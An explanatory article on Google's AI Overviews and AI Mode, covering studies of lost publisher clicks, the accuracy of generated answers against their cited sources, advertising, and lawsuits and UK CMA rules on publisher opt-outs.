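If our cat owner searches for "which vacuum cleaner is best for pet hair", Google may show her a few generated paragraphs, called an AI Overview, above the results. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024, and they had reached more than 100 countries by early 2025. AI Mode, a separate option, replaces the usual results page with a conversation. In both, a language model called Gemini writes the answer from web pages and links to some of them. If she chooses a vacuum cleaner without opening any of those pages, their publishers get no visitor and Google gets no click.

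### Clicks still help to choose the sources

The search engine has to find web pages before the model can ground an answer in them. According to passages from the court's 2025 remedies ruling quoted by Search Engine Land and Search Engine Journal, Google grounds Gemini with a technology called FastSearch, which is "derived primarily from the RankEmbed model" and produces "abbreviated, ranked web results". Google trains RankEmbed on click logs and raters' scores. If people who searched for vacuum cleaners in the past preferred certain reviews, FastSearch is more likely to pick similar ones for Gemini, even if nobody clicks anything in the finished answer.

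FastSearch saves time by retrieving fewer documents than ordinary search, but its results can be worse than fully ranked ones, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google FastSearch Is Faster Than Google Search*. A commentator outside Google, quoted in Search Engine Journal, suspects that it also skips some spam signals, which would explain why early AI Overviews cited spammy sites.

The sources that Google's AI Overviews cite can differ a good deal from the ordinary search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending American queries in March and April 2026. Nearly 30% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. A publisher can therefore contribute to an answer without ranking on the first page, and even the top-ranked publisher may be left out.

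Only 13.7% of these queries produced an AI Overview, but more than half of the queries were about sports. The rate was 65% for queries phrased as questions and 84% for those beginning with "how". It was 7.5% for politics and 27% for health. Google says it limits AI Overviews on sensitive topics but doesn't publish its criteria.

### How many clicks do the answers take?

The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a computer and followed each for two weeks in January and February 2026. A browser extension removed AI Overviews for one group and moved the other results up. A control group saw Google's normal pages. In both groups, over 95% of people either noticed no change or weren't sure.

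| Searches | Measure | AI Overview shown | AI Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that triggered an AI Overview | Clicks to other sites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| All that triggered an AI Overview | Searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |
| AI Overview at the top | Clicks to other sites per search | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| AI Overview lower down | Clicks to other sites per search | 0.68 | 0.69 |
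| No AI Overview triggered | Clicks to other sites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |

When AI Overviews appeared, they reduced clicks to other sites by 38%, even counting clicks on the links inside the answer. The last row is a check on the method. It covers pages the extension left unchanged, where the two groups behaved almost identically.

When Google's answer was at the top, the first organic result received 0.12 clicks per search instead of 0.23. This loss of about half is slightly more than the 44% a result lost in the Powermeter experiment when it dropped from first place to second. An answer lower down had no measurable effect, but Google chose where to put the answer, so the queries in the two cases may also have differed.

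AI Overviews appeared on 42% of the searches in this experiment. Based on the figures in the table, they would reduce clicks across all searches by about 15%, and the loss would grow if Google showed them more often. They did not change how much participants searched.

The experiment has limits. It is reported in a working paper, it did not cover phones, and its participants were paid survey-takers, who may search differently from other people. The extension sent a separate group to AI Mode for every search. That group clicked even less, but many of its members removed the extension or found ways around it, so its figures cover only those who stayed.

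*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German versions. Germany did not yet have AI Overviews as a standard feature in 2024. After May 2024, average monthly visits from search engines fell by 15.7% for the English articles and by 10.8% for the German ones. The English articles therefore received about 5.5% fewer visits than they would have if they had followed the German trend (0.843/0.892 = 0.945). A comparison with French articles gives 4.8%.

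Comparing only the English traffic before and after would have given an estimated loss nearly three times as large. The 5.5% is an average that includes many readers who never saw an AI Overview. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and if American readers accounted for the whole loss, their visits from search would have fallen by about 14%. But Google was also introducing AI Overviews in other countries during those months, so the American loss was probably smaller. The estimate would also include the effect of anything else that drew English-language readers away faster than German-language ones, such as quicker adoption of ChatGPT.

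AI Overviews can increase activity on a site they link to often. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study that found more comments and commenters on Reddit, one of the sites AI Overviews cite most frequently.

The most quoted figures come from the Pew Research Center, which recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues report that people clicked a result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the AI Overview on 1% of visits to pages that had one. The difference in result clicks remained after the researchers allowed for the length and wording of the query and for each person's habits.

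Pew's researchers don't claim that AI Overviews caused the difference, since Google may show them for questions that need fewer clicks anyway. Agarwal and Sen's table suggests that this problem is small. With the Overviews hidden, people clicked nearly as often in searches that would have triggered one (0.61) as in other searches (0.66). Pew also collected the results pages in April, after people had searched, so some pages may have changed.

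### Reading publishers' own figures

DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that click-through rates fell by as much as 89% in 2025, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic* reports smaller average drops in the Mail's click-through rate when an AI Overview was at the top, from 13% to 5% on computers and from 20% to 7% on phones.

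None of these figures measures a loss of readers. Carly Steven, who runs search optimisation at the Mail, told Press Gazette that the effect on its total traffic "remains small" (Tobitt (2026), *‘Search isn’t dead, it’s fragmenting’*). Among the British phone searches the Mail tracks that don't include its name, about 12% showed AI Overviews. But most of its search visitors type the name, and more than half of its users come directly. A company has a reason to report its worst number when it asks a regulator for help, and an executive addressing her industry may want to sound calm.

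A click-through rate can also fall without any loss of clicks. The head of one media group told Digiday that Google was showing one of its sites far more often, so the site's click-through rate had halved in a year even though clicks had "held up reasonably well".

Totals are also hard to interpret because they include people who go directly to a site. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that news sites lost direct visitors as well as visitors from search after May 2024, and answers on a results page can't easily explain the loss of direct visitors. Analytics companies' estimates add further error. Pagadala (2026), in *User First Intelligence*, compared two companies' estimates of monthly visits to the same new section of a website and found that one company's were 7.5 to 27 times the other's.

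### Google's reply

Google argues that AI Overviews make searching easier, which could lead people to search more. It also argues that the Overviews send publishers better visitors. Liz Reid, a Google vice president, says the Overviews reduce "bounce clicks", in which someone opens a page and quickly leaves. Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Overviews Cut Clicks Without Satisfaction Gain* notes that she gave no data showing that users benefit.

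If the lost clicks had mostly been bounces, the remaining visits should have been longer. In a later account of their experiment, Agarwal and Sen put the loss of clicks at 39.8% and report no difference between the groups in time spent on the pages or in how often people left quickly. This is fairly direct evidence against the claim about quality. The evidence on total searches is weaker, because two weeks is too short to show whether people gradually bring more questions to Google.

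Users with and without AI Overviews also gave nearly the same ratings for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. This is evidence against a large benefit, but an answer that saved someone twenty seconds could easily not show up in a single five-point rating given after two weeks of searching.

### What can Google learn when nobody clicks?

In Pew's data, people ended their browsing session after 26% of search pages with an AI Overview, compared with 16% of pages without one. Some had presumably found what they needed and others had given up, but the log looks the same in both cases.

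Which clicks disappear probably matters more to Google than how many. It once cut more than a quarter of the history in its click table without much harm, and a 15% loss is smaller. But the first result loses more clicks than any other. If a page gets 23 clicks per hundred searches without an answer above it and 12 with one, a system that ignored the answer would rate the page about half as relevant as before. Google knows when it showed an answer, so it can correct for the effect in much the same way as it corrects for position.

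Correcting for a change in who clicks would be harder. People who want a single fact may stop at the answer, while those who want a detailed comparison click through to the pages. A ranking trained on the remaining clicks could favour long, detailed pages, even for people who want something short.

Google has other evidence. Raters can compare an answer with its sources, and its logs already include scrolling and hovering. In AI Mode, people also ask follow-up questions, but like the extra queries during Bing's bug, these can mean interest or frustration. It isn't publicly known how much weight Google gives each of these when choosing sources for its answers. The company could measure the overall effect by withholding AI Overviews from a random group for several months and counting how often those people came back.

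Publishers have had far less information. In December 2026 Google began showing them how many clicks they get from AI Overviews and AI Mode, ahead of a deadline set by the CMA. Digiday's *Google expands AI search click data to publishers globally* reports Google's findings that nearly a third of clicks in these features go to a site the user hasn't visited in the past year, and that half of the sites that appear in them daily have a higher click-through rate there than in search overall.

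The second finding is less reassuring than it sounds because a site's overall rate includes all the times it appeared far down a page, where hardly anyone clicks. If that rate is 2%, a link in an answer at the top might get 3%, but the same page might have had 20% as the first result with no answer above it. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) checked the websites available to him and found that Google's claim was false for most of them, though he says they aren't a fair sample. He also points out that the new reports can't show how much traffic the answers have displaced.

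One site opted out of Google's AI features and estimated that they had supplied 21% of its clicks from Google. Clicks on its ordinary listings may have risen after it opted out (Southern (2026), *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*). In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, links inside the AI answers supplied about 8% of clicks, so the value of appearing in them probably varies a lot between sites.

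### Do the answers match their sources?

Xu and colleagues broke 7,491 AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and used a language model to compare each claim with the pages the answer cited. The pages supported 89% of the claims. An average answer made 13 claims, so one or two lacked support.

About 2.7% of claims contradicted a source. For example, one answer said that the Artemis II spacecraft orbits the Moon, but according to the sources it would loop around without entering orbit. The sources contradicted each other on another 1.4%. The remaining 7% did not appear in the text the researchers had collected, but that text left out social media and YouTube. Since YouTube, Facebook and Instagram supplied about 13% of the citations, some of those claims may have had support. The checking seems sound, because human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts from the model.

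A claim can also match its source and still be false. The sites that AI Overviews cited averaged 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results, but the researchers had scores for only 60% of the citations and 49% of the ordinary results. An earlier study that sorted sites into broad categories found the opposite. Answers with better sources did not reflect them noticeably more accurately, so choosing better pages won't by itself stop the model from misreporting what they say.

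Audits of health answers have found worse results. Chapekis and colleagues cite a 2025 study of questions about pregnancy and baby care, in which AI Overviews appeared for 84% of searches, gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings.

The citations are spread across more sites than the ordinary results. The five most common sites supplied 20% of citations, compared with 47% of first-page links. Gemini therefore draws on a wider range of sites, but the smaller ones gain little if only one visit in a hundred leads to a click on a source. The mix of sources also depends on the product. In one company's data for October 2026, Pagadala found that video and community sites typically supplied 21% of citations in Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, and between 0.6% and 9.2% in ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and the Gemini chatbot. The paper has one author and has not been peer reviewed,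 but the contrast held in all eleven industries it covered.

A generated answer can change opinions even when the results below it stay the same. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested this by showing about 2,000 people mock results pages on subjects such as raw milk. The pages had a summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. The summaries shifted people's attitudes and their support for policies, particularly among those who knew little about the subject or trusted AI more. A summary in the middle of the page also had an effect. The researchers made the summaries one-sided on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often Google's own answers lean one way.

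### Advertising around the answer

Google has put advertisements inside AI Overviews, and by late 2025 it had extended them to more devices and countries, according to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan. It still sells the usual ad slots on the same pages, sometimes above the answer.

In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people clicked about 0.02 advertisements per search whether or not the answer appeared. Such clicks are rare, so the experiment could have missed a moderate change. The marketing agency Seer Interactive reported that the click-through rate on paid links was 13% without an AI Overview and 6% with one. But Seer did not assign the answers at random, and people who ask "how" or "why" may be less inclined to buy anything anyway.

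If the experiment is right, AI Overviews take visitors from publishers and leave Google's advertising income roughly unchanged. At least half of the pages they cite carry display advertising, so a lost visit usually costs the publisher money. Google loses a little too, because it sells some of those advertisements. More money is at stake as AI Overviews spread to shopping. AdExchanger cites figures from the software company Semrush in which the commercial share of searches with an AI Overview rose from 6% in January 2025 to 19% in October.

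OpenAI began testing labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers in the United States in February 2026 and said the ads would not influence the answers. To check such a promise, outsiders would have to compare many answers to the same question with and without an interested advertiser. None of the studies described here does this for either company.

Advertisers can also try to influence the search engine's answer through its sources. A publishing executive told Digiday that brands pay the executive's company for "the influence on the actual paragraph of the answer" and care little about clicks. If a vacuum cleaner maker sponsors an article and Gemini repeats the article's claims, the person searching may see no label showing who paid.

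### Can publishers refuse?

Until recently, publishers could stay out of AI Overviews mainly by using a setting that also removed the text under their links in ordinary search. In the 2025 remedies ruling, Judge Amit Mehta declined to order a better option because no publisher had testified, writing that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, argues that Agarwal and Sen have now supplied the evidence, too late for that case.

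Penske Media, which publishes Rolling Stone, and the education company Chegg sued Google over AI Overviews. They argued that Google was using its search monopoly to make websites supply material for its answers, since a site that refused risked losing its place in the results. Judge Mehta dismissed both suits at the end of September 2026. He held that the companies had shown only an "expectation" of receiving traffic in return for free content, and that "an expectation is not an agreement" (Engadget, *Judge dismisses lawsuits claiming Google's AI Overviews siphon web traffic*). More evidence of lost clicks would not have been enough, because he based the decision on what antitrust law covers and did not rule on how many readers the answers had taken. Mehta said he was not "unsympathetic" to publishers but thought the problem might be one for Congress or regulators (Rao, 2026, *Are AI Overviews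 killing websites?*). Similar suits by two newspaper companies, Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers, had failed in federal court in March.

The UK regulator, the CMA, gave Google "strategic market status" in October 2025, which allows it to set rules for the company's conduct without proving that Google broke the law. On 3 June 2026 it required Google to let publishers withhold their content from AI features without losing their place in ordinary results. Google must also credit publishers with clear links and let them keep their content out of the fine-tuning of AI models (Mann (2026), *CMA imposes Google publisher AI opt-out*). Most of the duties took effect after six months. Google has nine months, until March 2027, to let publishers make the choice for individual pages, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK*.

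Later in June the CMA also required Google to rank organic results objectively, as Saran (2026) reports in *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search*. A further rule on how users choose a search engine was still a proposal in late October.

An opt-out gives a publisher control over its own pages but may not bring its readers back. If ten sites review vacuum cleaners and one withholds its review, Gemini can write from the other nine, and the answer still sits above the tenth site's link. That site loses its citation and doesn't regain the clicks lost to the answer. If all ten withheld their reviews, Google would have to pay for them or publish a worse answer, but each site would be tempted to opt back in. Agarwal and Sen therefore suggest more prominent links or licence payments, though they warn that large publishers could negotiate better terms than small ones.

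The European Commission opened its own case in December 2025, according to News Ghana's *Britain Orders Google To Let Publishers Opt Out*. In late November 2026, the Commission was still examining how Google's AI search affects publishers, and so were the competition authorities of Brazil and India.
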